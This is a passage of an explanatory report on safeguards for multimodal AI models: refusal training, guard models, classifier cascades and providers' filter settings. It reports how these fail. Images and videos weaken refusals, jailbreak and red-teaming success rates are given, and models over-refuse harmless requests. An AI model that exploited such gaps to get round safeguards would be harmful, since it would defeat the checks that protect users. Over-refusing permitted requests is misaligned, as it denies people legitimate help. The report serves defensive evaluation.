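| o3 | Refusal | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The human ratings matter because OpenAI's automatic helpfulness score favours the new method almost by definition. A hard refusal scores 1 out of 4, while an answer with safety information or useful alternatives scores 2 or 3. The controlled model's gain of more than one point on malicious requests partly reflects that choice of scoring. OpenAI had certainly changed its view of a good refusal, since the one-line apology it wanted from GPT-4V in 2023 would have earned the lowest score in 2025.

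OpenAI's study reports no separate results for images or speech, although the company later used safe completion in ChatGPT Images 2.0. The right partial answer can be less obvious when a request includes an image. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) considers requests to read out harmful text in a picture. The user may have a good reason to know what the text says, but copying it could help spread it. *DUAL-Bench* counts a safe completion separately from compliance and refusal, so a model doesn't lose credit for a careful answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious variation, in which the model still refuses the same requests but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

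### When text training fails on pictures

GPT-4o's results suggest that safety training carries over easily to speech, but results for images are much less encouraging. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 examples from eight categories of harmful request, each with a text version and a version that combined text with an image. Across four open models, the average refusal rate was 31.61 percentage points lower for the combined versions, and two of the models refused less than 5% of them. The refusal rate fell by 26.02 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 22.12 points for Gemini-3-Flash.

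The models understood the pictures and, when they did not refuse, usually gave answers that addressed the harmful request at least partly. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions of each harmful request meant the same thing, and they said yes in 97% and 98% of cases, respectively.

The researchers then examined the models' internal activity. Harmful text usually produced activity in a region that led to a refusal, but harmful combinations of text and image usually produced activity outside it. When the researchers shifted the activity into that region, the models refused even harmless requests. The models therefore still had the refusal behavior they had learned from text, but the images weren't triggering it. Training the models to move harmful combinations into the refusal region raised the average refusal rate to 99%, with a loss of less than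 2% on ordinary tasks. The researchers demonstrated this only on open models.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, got a result that at first seems to conflict with this one. They ran about 11,300 tests on each of ten vision-language models, using three types of question and eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmful photograph and harmful words drawn as a picture. When the typed question was openly harmful, adding an image usually made little difference, and five of the models refused more than 90% of the time in every image condition.

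The models did worse when the written prompt was neutral and only the picture contained harmful content. The researchers showed them an activity, either in a photograph or as text in a picture, and asked for detailed steps to perform it. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% for harmful photographs and from 61.7% to 100% for pictures of harmful text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the photographs and 89.2% of the pictures of text. The models seem to refuse harmful words, even in a picture, more readily than harmful scenes.

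A harmful typed question still triggers a refusal when a picture accompanies it. When the picture carries part of the meaning, the text alone may not be enough to trigger one, which probably explains the difference between the two studies.

Li and colleagues also looked for the neurons responsible for refusals. For harmful text, they found an average of 88 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, that had a strong effect. Holding these neurons at the level they had during safe requests cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search for harmful images found no more than nine neurons in any model, and changing them had no consistent effect. Refusal of harmful images seems to be spread across many neurons, which may make it harder to strengthen.

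Text training can also fail when the output format changes. Some models answer a question about a picture by giving the coordinates of an object, which other software can then use. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusals learned in written answers did not reliably carry over to these coordinates. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on more written refusals made it worse at refusing to give coordinates. Training on examples in the coordinate format improved both kinds of refusal. Across two models, it raised coordinate refusals by 77 to 95 points on two tests, and by 64 to 85 points on a type of harm that the training had left out.

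*Text2VLM* (2025) also found that models refused less often when text-only tests were converted into combinations of text and images, especially for harmful medical requests. On its other tests, the models were already poor at refusing the plain-text versions, so there was little safety training to carry over to images.

Video adds events that unfold over time. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) tested 24 models, seven of them proprietary, and paired each video with an openly harmful question and a harmless-sounding one. The attack success rate was 28.1% higher with the harmless-sounding questions, and 8.6% higher on average with videos than with still images. Larger models were not necessarily safer. With harmless-sounding questions, attacks succeeded 68.7% of the time against the smallest of three Qwen2.5-VL models and 74.0% against the largest. *SafeVid* (2025) provides video-specific training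 data and two tests of 1,380 questions each, which share no videos or questions with that data.

### Harm that appears only in the combination

Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the accompanying photo shows fresh food and dangerous if the food has spoiled. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this problem *cross-modal safety drift*. It proposes making a model more cautious in these cases by using the internal signals that harmful text triggers.

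Several tests try to measure whether models can recognise such harm. *VLSU*, a framework from Apple researchers Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), assesses text and images together and separates borderline content from clearly unsafe content. *JOINTMMSAFE*, a workshop paper on the same problem, found that models were more than 90% accurate when either the text or the image gave a clear warning, but did consistently worse when they had to combine the two.

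The same problem can arise with no text at all. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, give the example of three pictures showing scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each is acceptable alone, but together they suggest a suicide by overdose. The researchers gave models 574 sets of pictures, half of them harmful, and asked whether each set was safe:

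| Model | Harmful sets recognised | Harmless sets recognised |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before special training | 45.0% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, after special training | 92.0% | 90.2% |

Claude recognised more of the harmful sets of pictures than any other model, but it was also the worst at recognising harmless ones. The small Qwen model improved greatly after training on 2,294 examples with short explanations of how the pictures fitted together, though it had an advantage because the test came from the same collection as its training examples. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini helped label that collection, so their scores aren't entirely independent of it. Recognising a harmful set when asked is also easier than noticing the problem during an ordinary conversation and declining to help.

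High scores on tests of combined harm may also be misleading, because a model could do well without considering the image and text together. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a shortcut in each of the five public tests they examined. Images alone could predict the correct labels. When two prompts shared the same photograph, a simple classifier that never saw the photograph could tell the safe prompt from the unsafe one, scoring 0.9645 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

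Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, found a similar shortcut inside a model. They trained a classifier to detect hidden harm from the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, with about 88% accuracy. But the classifier's average score for hidden harm was 0.812 with the image and 0.824 without it, so it was mostly detecting something in the text. A better test would change the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it. *EviSafe* (2026) does this with 1,181 scenarios and 2,452 altered versions, and also asks models what evidence they relied on.

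### The limits of training

Training can make a model very likely to refuse a request, but the model may still answer it sometimes. If GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice, it failed to refuse 28 in every 1,000. A user can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 25 attempts would give about an even chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may refuse some requests every time, but a high refusal rate on single requests is still weaker protection than it sounds.

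Wording and format add to the uncertainty. In OpenAI's pyrotechnics example, a change of tone alone altered o3's decision. A developer can train on more variations, but users will always find some that the training missed, and each new kind of output may need its own training examples.

Changing a trained behaviour takes time. Even a model that reasons about a policy learned that policy in training, so editing the policy document doesn't change what the model learned. To adopt its new rule on wrongdoing, OpenAI had to make new examples and change the rewards. Writing a new system prompt is quicker but less dependable. For models that return coordinates, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* found that safety instructions in the prompt did not ensure safe behaviour and could increase refusals of harmless requests. Editing the model's internal activity is also difficult. Park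 and colleagues could alter the signal for hidden harm in Qwen3.5, but found no reliable way to suppress it without disturbing how the model represented harmless inputs.

Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and pictures make this worse. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B harmless questions with no image, it refused 2.0% of them. It refused 25.4% when an unrelated harmful photograph was attached, and 42.9% when the picture contained harmful words. Developers can limit this by including harmless examples in the training and checking the results. For example, the training for coordinates kept over-refusal at or below 5.3% on the kinds of request it covered.

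Borderline requests leave less room for improvement, because making a model more willing to answer them can also make it more willing to answer dangerous ones. In *JOINTMMSAFE*, changing how the instructions were framed cut the refusal rate for borderline content from 62.4% to 10.4%, but with the new framing the refusal rate for clearly unsafe content was only 53.9%.

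## Checking inputs and outputs while the product runs

A developer can change how a trained model handles borderline requests by retraining it, which is slow, or by rewriting its system prompt, which is quicker but less dependable. A separate check is also quick to change, and it doesn't rely on the model to follow new instructions. Such a check usually scores a request or an answer for each kind of harm, and the product blocks anything that scores above a threshold. For example, the developer can lower the threshold for sexual images and raise it for cartoon violence in one afternoon.

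### What each check receives

A check can judge only the material it receives, which explains many of its mistakes.

| Check | What it receives | What it decides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The typed prompt | Whether the words break a policy | The harm is in the picture |
| Text extraction | Words found in an image | Whether those words break a policy | The text is hard to read, or the image has none |
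| Transcript moderation | A written version of speech | Whether the spoken words break a policy | The harm is in the voice or other sounds |
| Hash matching | The fingerprint of an uploaded file | Whether it matches a known abuse image | The image is new |
| Image classifier | A picture | Whether it shows forbidden content | The harm depends on what the user wants done with it |
| Joint analysis | The picture and prompt together | Whether the combination is harmful | The connection between them is subtle |
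| Output check | The finished picture or answer | Whether the product may show it | The harm depends on facts outside the output |

Checking a request's text and image together can catch harmful combinations that separate checks would miss, such as an instruction to "add blood to his shirt" when the photograph shows a politician at a rally.

Hash matching requires the least judgement, and a match is strong evidence that an image is a known abuse image. A classifier that looks for new abuse images has to estimate what each image shows, so it will make more mistakes.

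OpenAI could reuse a filter it already had by moderating transcripts in GPT-4o's voice mode. But a transcript leaves out background noises, sound effects and whose voice it is, and the words alone may not show whether the speaker was joking or making a threat.

Developers also have to choose whether to check the request, the answer or both. NVIDIA, which hosts Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4, describes the tradeoff. Checking the request can stop harmful content before the main model responds. Checking only the answer lets the main model try to handle a bad request safely, and the guard blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking requests reduced violations more than checking answers did, but caused more refusals.

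### The checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI documented in September 2026, combines several of these checks in three stages. First, a language model reviews the request. Second, a monitor and a joint analysis of the photograph and prompt check the generator's inputs. Third, the monitor reviews the finished picture.

Stopping a request at the first stage saves the most computing power, because the product hasn't started making a picture. But this stage also offers the least evidence of what the picture will show, so a check can let through a harmless-sounding request that produces a forbidden picture, or block an alarming one that would have produced a harmless picture. At the last stage, the product can check the picture itself, but it has already used the computing power to make it.

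OpenAI has changed how the first stage works. In April, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) described it as a set of safety classifiers. By September, OpenAI was using a language model with prompts written for the purpose. A prompt is presumably quicker to revise than a classifier, which may need new labelled examples whenever the policy changes. But the check now depends on how well a general model follows its instructions.

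The monitor checks both the inputs and the output, so OpenAI doesn't have to build two separate models. However, if it misidentifies a symbol in an uploaded photograph, it may well misidentify the same symbol in the generated image. The language model in the first stage offers some protection against this. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0, checks on the prompt caught some violating images that checks on the image itself missed.

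The monitor also applies a separate policy on biological weapons to every input and output, because image generators can now draw detailed diagrams with readable text. A bioweapons expert who examined pictures from Images 2.0 for OpenAI found that a few were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. Such a picture could look like a textbook page, which a classifier trained to find nudity or gore isn't designed to flag. Images 2.5 scored below OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, but the company kept the policy as a precaution.

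OpenAI built a test set of 772 images to measure this part of the monitor in Images 2.0. The company reports that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text system for biological risk, but doesn't give either number.

### Stopping an answer partway through

GPT-4o's voice classifier runs while the model speaks and ends the conversation if the model departs from its preset voice. OpenAI tested it on speech in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. In those tests, its recall was 1.0 and its precision in English was 0.96.

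The recall figure should carry over to real use if the test included the right kinds of deviation. The precision figure may not, because it also depends on the share of test clips that were deviations, which OpenAI doesn't report. If half of them were, the classifier must have flagged about 4% of the normal clips. At that rate, if only one clip in a thousand were a deviation in real use, about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The real false-positive rate is probably much lower, since OpenAI could hardly have launched a product that cut off 4% of normal conversations, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

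Text products that display an answer as the model writes it have a similar problem. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a guard that reads the protected model's internal activity during generation. Of the harmful answers it detected in tests, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. Stopping those answers at that point would keep most of each one from reaching the user. But the figure excludes harmful answers the guard missed, and a dangerous detail could still appear in the first few lines.

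Some versions of PGuard keep a summary of the earlier text, while a simpler version judges each position separately. When versions that used moving averages of the earlier text flagged a sample, the risk score stayed above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens (short pieces of text) about 93% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the simpler version. A steady score is more useful to a product that has to decide whether to interrupt an answer, because a brief spike may be a false alarm.

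Speed also limits which guard a developer can use. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) timed several text guards in *REALGUARD*. GuardReasoner-8B, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, took 792 milliseconds per decision. Llama Guard 3-8B took 29 milliseconds, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 64. GPT-4o usually began replying to speech in 320 milliseconds, so waiting for GuardReasoner would more than triple the delay.

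The extra time does improve accuracy somewhat. GuardReasoner did much better than Llama Guard 3 at judging both requests and answers, although Qwen3Guard matched it overall with much less delay. Liu and colleagues also trained GuardReasoner to reason internally instead of writing out its reasoning, which cut the time to 57 milliseconds and slightly improved its average score. A separate model can write an explanation later if someone needs to review the decision.

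### Guard models that anyone can download

Developers without OpenAI's resources can start with a published guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4. Meta cut its Llama 4 Scout model down to 12 billion parameters and trained the result to classify text and images. Llama Guard 4 labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and lists which of 14 categories the unsafe content violates, including violent crime, privacy and self-harm. One category, the abuse of tools that run code, applies only to text.

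Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 4 on model answers show how much it can miss:

| Type of conversation | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| One image | 41% | 9% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% |

The guard therefore missed more than half of the unsafe answers in conversations with one image, though it did 10 percentage points better than the previous version. Meta also warns that judging content about defamation, intellectual property and elections can require current facts that the guard doesn't have, and recommends more complex systems for products where those harms matter most.

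NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, released in March 2026, is smaller, with 4 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and, optionally, one image and the answer. It classifies the request and the answer separately, so a developer can tell whether a harmful request got a safe answer. The one-image limit is a serious restriction, because several images can be harmful together even if each is acceptable alone. The guard also resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, which could make small print in a scanned document unreadable.

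NVIDIA reports most of its results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, *P*, and recall, *R*, into one number between 0 and 1:

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

F1 can be misleading when a test contains no harmless examples. Nemotron 3 scored an F1 of 0.73 on MM-SafetyBench, a public set of harmful requests with images. Because every request is harmful, a guard can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is automatically perfect. NVIDIA's accuracy figure of 0.56 is more informative because it means the guard caught only 56% of the requests.

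To measure false alarms, NVIDIA ran the guard on three general tests of image understanding and assumed that everything in them was harmless. The guard flagged 0.1% of questions about diagrams (AI2D), 2.3% of questions across many academic subjects (MMMU), and 5.8% of questions about scanned documents (DocVQA). A company that processes invoices might therefore get many more false alarms than one that helps children with science homework.

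In *PGuard*, Alibaba reports that Llama Guard 4 averaged an F1 of 0.474 on eight sets of requests with images. It scored 0.779 on FigStep, where the picture contains harmful words, but 0.129 on VLSBench, where a harmful picture accompanies harmless text. PGuard itself averaged 0.741, though Alibaba was comparing its own product with a competitor's. Meta had declined to publish such comparisons because guards follow different policies, so some of the apparent mistakes may be disagreements about what to forbid. But policy differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, given the low recall that Meta itself measured.

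*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison that brings together nearly 184,000 text, image, audio and video examples from 37 sources and tests 15 models. Some of the models were specialised guards, and others were general models asked to judge whether the content was safe. The tests didn't include Llama Guard 4 or Nemotron 3.

The models caught an average of 39% of harmful requests made by combining harmless text with a harmless image. When a single input contained the harm, average recall was 89% for images, 90% for audio and 42% for video. The models also wrongly flagged an average of 46% of harmless pictures paired with harmless instructions worded like those in known attacks.

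Four of the models show how differently guards can fail:

| Model | Harmful combinations caught | Ordinary image questions wrongly flagged | Harmless requests with attack-like wording wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 1% | 25% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 21% | 74% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 3% |

GuardReasoner-Omni caught the largest share of harmful combinations but flagged a fifth of ordinary image questions. OmniGuard rarely raised false alarms, but it missed almost every harmful combination. The two general models, Gemini and MiMo, balanced these two kinds of error better than either specialised guard, although they would probably cost more to run on every request.

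Wang and colleagues then replaced the videos' content with blanks to test whether the guards were responding to that content. Only two of the 13 models tested on video alone caught more than 90% of the harmful examples. Those two, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, also flagged about half of the completely blank videos as unsafe. Their high recall may therefore reflect a tendency to flag videos more than an ability to recognise harm.

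Further training didn't remove the tradeoff between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms. When the researchers trained Qwen3-Omni-30B on safety examples, its score for detecting attacks rose by 21.2 points, but its average score for avoiding false alarms on blank inputs and attack-like wording fell by 12.4. These results come from public test sets, which contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic, so a developer would still need to know how often the guard wrongly flags the product's own users.

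### When violations are rare

Suppose a product receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 violates its policy. That makes 1,000 violating requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that the product's check catches 95% of violating requests, a higher recall than any guard above achieved on harmful combinations of text and image.

| | False-positive rate of 0.5% | False-positive rate of 0.05% |
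|---|---:|---:|
| Violating requests caught | 950 | 950 |
| Violating requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 16% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.5%, about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. Cutting the rate to 0.05% spares 45,000 users a day from being wrongly blocked, but five out of six blocks are still mistakes.

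The general formula uses *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the share of requests that violate the policy:

*precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))*

When violations are rare, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the violation rate for half of the blocks to be correct. In this example, it would have to be just under 0.01%, or about one harmless request in 10,500. At any higher rate, most of the blocked requests will be harmless.

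That can still be acceptable. To choose a threshold, a developer needs to compare the harm of missing a violation with the harm of blocking a harmless request. Suppose a higher threshold would reduce false positives from 0.5% to 0.05% but also reduce recall from 95% to 80%. Each day, the product would wrongly block 45,000 fewer requests but let through 150 more violations, or one more violation for every 300 harmless requests it stopped blocking.

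That is probably a good trade for mildly gory pictures, but it would be a terrible one for sexual images of children or instructions for making a nerve agent, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category. PGuard also uses different thresholds for requests and answers, and for text alone and text with images.

The false-positive rate depends on who is using the product. Alibaba found that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.47% of requests and 0.68% of answers on ordinary questions about images. Meta reported 9% for answers in conversations with one image, a higher rate probably because its test included many borderline but harmless answers. A developer who relied on Meta's figure might reject a usable guard, while Alibaba's figure might be too low for a product that serves crime novelists or emergency doctors.

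The right response to a flag also depends on precision. If 98% of flags are wrong, blocking every flagged request is hard to justify for most harms, and punishing the users would be worse. But the flags are still useful for choosing which requests to examine more closely, because in the example about 1 in 54 flagged requests is a real violation, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all requests.

### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger check

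A *cascade* checks all traffic with a method that takes little compute, then checks the requests it flags with a more accurate method that takes more. The first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only leads to a second check.

Suppose the first check in the example sends a tenth of all requests to the second and catches 98% of the violations. The second check now receives about a million requests, 980 of which are violations. If it has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, it will catch 931 violations and wrongly block about 5,000 harmless requests. The system now makes a tenth as many wrong blocks as before but misses 19 more violations. Real results would probably be worse, because harmless requests that look suspicious to the first check are also likely to be harder for the second.

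Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

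Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that withstood thousands of hours of red teaming but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

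The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that including training examples based on the constitution's permitted topics improved resistance to attacks by more than 40%, probably because they helped the classifiers learn the boundary between harmless and harmful content. In early experiments, Anthropic also reduced false positives by finding topics that the classifiers wrongly blocked, adding them to the constitution as harmless, and retraining.

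Anthropic then found that an answer could look harmless alone but plainly harmful when read with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that judges the answer and the request together. Red teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate fell by about half, although two is a small number to base a comparison on. The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair.

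The researchers next built a cascade, in which a first classifier sent roughly 10% of traffic to a second that cost about three times as much to run. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier, with about the same rate of serious weaknesses. The first classifier accounted for about 77% of the cost because it had to check everything, so any further large saving had to come from making it cheaper.

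Their solution was a *linear probe*, a very small classifier that reads the internal activity Claude already produces while writing an answer. For each token *t*, it multiplies the activity *a* by a set of learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*p = σ(w · a + b)*

Here *σ* is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the totals over several neighbouring tokens before converting them, so a single odd word wouldn't make a whole conversation look harmful. The probe needs almost no extra computation because Claude has already done most of it. When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier and a probe judge the exchange together.

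| | First generation | 2026 successor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Wrong refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless requests during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also describe it as the rate at which the system flagged production traffic, which would include any correct flags. Either way, it suggests that the system would wrongly block at most about 1 in 2,000 requests.

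In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, people made 198,000 attempts against the final system and found one serious weakness. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. Experts outside the main testing programme had found such attacks in the earlier cascade, which lacked the probe, though they needed great effort and automated tools. It would therefore be unwise to treat the final system as unbreakable. The final system's low error rate applies to a narrow group of text requests, and a check on pictures that has to cover nudity, violence, hate and deception will have many more borderline cases.

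Google DeepMind uses a slightly different cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with two thresholds. The system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, immediately flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the rest to a language model. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone while using it on only 8% of requests, though the margins of error were wide. The language model doesn't have to review obvious violations, but it also can't correct the probe when a wrong score falls outside the two thresholds.

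The probes also had trouble with long inputs. If a probe averages its scores over an entire document, a short harmful passage among thousands of harmless words barely changes the result. The researchers got better results by using the highest scores instead of the average. Their findings helped Google deploy probes in Gemini, but the methods did not greatly reduce how often attackers succeeded once they adapted. The main experiments covered only text requests, so they don't show whether a probe could detect harm in an image or a voice.

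Another weakness of every cascade is that the second check never receives the violations that the first one misses. When Alibaba added a stronger guard behind PGuard, the overall score on a jailbreak test rose from 95.16 to 96.72, entirely because the second guard removed false alarms. On harmless traffic, PGuard flagged 0.215% of answers, and the second guard reduced the share blocked to 0.056%.

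The first threshold therefore needs to be low enough to catch nearly all harmful requests, even if many harmless ones also go on to the second check. For the two-classifier cascade, Anthropic set it so that the first classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from its own red teaming. The second threshold can be much higher, because the second check decides whether the user gets an answer.

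## Chat product or API: who runs which safeguard

An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and receive its answers. The company using the API sometimes chooses the thresholds for the model's filters. For example, a game studio that uses Gemini this way to write dialogue may want to allow more violence than Google would in its own app.

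In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the provider writes the system prompt, sets the filters, designs the interface and keeps the records. An API customer writes the system prompt and designs the interface itself. It can often loosen some filters and can sometimes stop the provider from keeping its users' conversations. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but many of the safeguards around it are gone unless the customer replaces them.

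The provider also knows less about who is making a request through an API. OpenAI can suspend a ChatGPT user who keeps making forbidden requests, but an API customer may be a business with thousands of users, and suspending the business would cut off all of them.

A provider can sell one model with two levels of protection. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Fable is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic uses the term "Covered Models" for models such as these, whose abilities it thinks call for extra rules.

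### Settings at four providers

OpenAI's *Image generation* lists two levels of filtering, "auto" and "low", but no option to turn filtering off. The adjustable filters described in Google's *Safety settings* are off by default. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure with its filters on by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes real-time classifiers that stay on even for customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep.

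| | OpenAI | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) | Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | Scan of uploaded images for child abuse material; some filtering of all image prompts and generated images | Block on content that endangers children | Real-time safety classifiers on Fable models | None listed as fixed |
| What customers can loosen | Image filtering, from "auto" to "low" | Filters for harassment, hate, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks | None listed | Severity thresholds; turning filters off has required approval |
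| Default for text | Automated checks on each interaction | Adjustable filters off | Classifiers on for Fable models | Block from medium severity up |
| Default for images | "Auto" for generated images | Separate guides for image generators | None listed separately | Block from medium severity up, plus checks for identifying people in photos or depicting public figures |
| Data kept to detect misuse | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days | Not covered in its filter guides | 30 days for Covered Models; up to 2 years for flagged content | None stored for filtering; separate terms for abuse monitoring |
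| Identity checks or special access | Possible verification of the organisation for image models; approval for zero retention | Restricted option to receive scores without blocking | Approved partners only for Mythos; approval for zero retention | Full filter control only for some existing customers |

Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default because it considers the model safe enough for most uses. Microsoft by default adds a separate check, even for requests the model would probably refuse. A company that moved its app from Azure to Gemini and relied on the default settings of each would lose that check, perhaps without noticing.

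Gemini's filters also depend on which Google service the customer uses. In the Gemini API, they can block the request or the answer, based only on the probability that the content is unsafe. Google Cloud applies its configurable filters only to answers. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says that its API also uses the severity of the harm by default, while its web console uses probability alone. The two measures can differ. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the slashing is more severe.

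Google Cloud doesn't update the configurable filter for a model version it has already released, so a customer who stays on an older model keeps that model's filter and misses the quick updates that system-level safeguards usually allow.

Azure's defaults vary too. In what Microsoft calls serverless deployments, it filters text from medium severity up and images from low severity up, which is stricter. Filtering isn't available for some types of model in that service. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm specifically in eight languages, so customers who serve speakers of other languages, such as Polish or Arabic, can't assume the filters will work as well.

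### Customers with special access

A cybersecurity company may need answers that would be dangerous to give a criminal. A filter usually can't tell from the request which of them sent it, so the provider can check who the customer is and give approved organisations a less restricted version. Anthropic does this with Mythos.

According to an older Microsoft guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, every customer could adjust the filter thresholds but needed approval to turn filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. A new company could therefore make the filters less strict but had little prospect of removing them all.

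Any Google Cloud customer can turn off Gemini's adjustable filters, but then receives no safety scores. A company that wanted to build its own rules on those scores would need the setting that returns them without blocking anything, and Google restricts access to that setting.

A provider that vets an organisation learns little about that organisation's users. If a vetted company puts the less restricted model in a public app, people the provider never vetted can use it, so the company has to control access as well.

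### When the provider keeps no records

By default, OpenAI logs API customers' prompts, answers and classifier results and keeps them for up to 30 days to detect misuse. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. They are then responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. Even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its scan flags as possible child abuse material so that people can review them.

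Retention also varies with the type of content. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs when its API transcribes or translates recorded speech, but keeps them for up to 30 days when the API turns text into speech.

Without records, a provider can still check each request but can't easily spot patterns across requests. If someone keeps retrying a request that the model usually refuses, a log lets the provider notice the repeated refusals and step in.

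Anthropic says this is one reason it keeps data from Covered Models for 30 days, a rule it introduced on June 9, 2026. It also wants to find espionage and extortion campaigns whose individual requests look harmless. Automated systems review the data, and only a small group of approved staff can read a conversation, for example after a system flags it.

For other Claude models, Anthropic does not keep prompts and answers by default, according to its *API and data retention*, although some features need storage. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Those results could show that an account repeatedly triggers alarms, but not what its users asked.

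Many businesses can't let a provider hold medical records or confidential plans. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes Private Safety Processing as a compromise. The customer stores the content, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. But Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data. In the meantime, it allows some customers to use Fable with zero retention for a limited time.

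OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a detection rate, so it is hard to judge how much monitoring the compromise preserves. False alarms may also be harder to resolve, because OpenAI's staff can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it.

### The cost of adding a check

Customers can build some of the missing layers themselves. Google Cloud compares several ways to do so with Gemini:

| Safeguard | What the customer controls | Main weakness | Extra cost and delay listed |
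|---|---|---|---|
| Configurable filters | The threshold for each category | No custom categories; some wrong blocks and missed harms | None |
| System instructions | Any rule it can put into words | The model may not follow them, and attackers may get around them | None |
| Gemini as a filter | A full policy covering text, images, audio and video | A few missed harms | Both |

Google gives no prices or times. System instructions usually add a small cost because the model has to process them with every request. Using Gemini as a filter means calling a second model, and Google suggests using one of its faster, cheaper versions. An app that checked both the request and the answer would make three calls instead of one. It could check the request while the main model was working, but it would have to wait for the model to finish before checking the complete answer.

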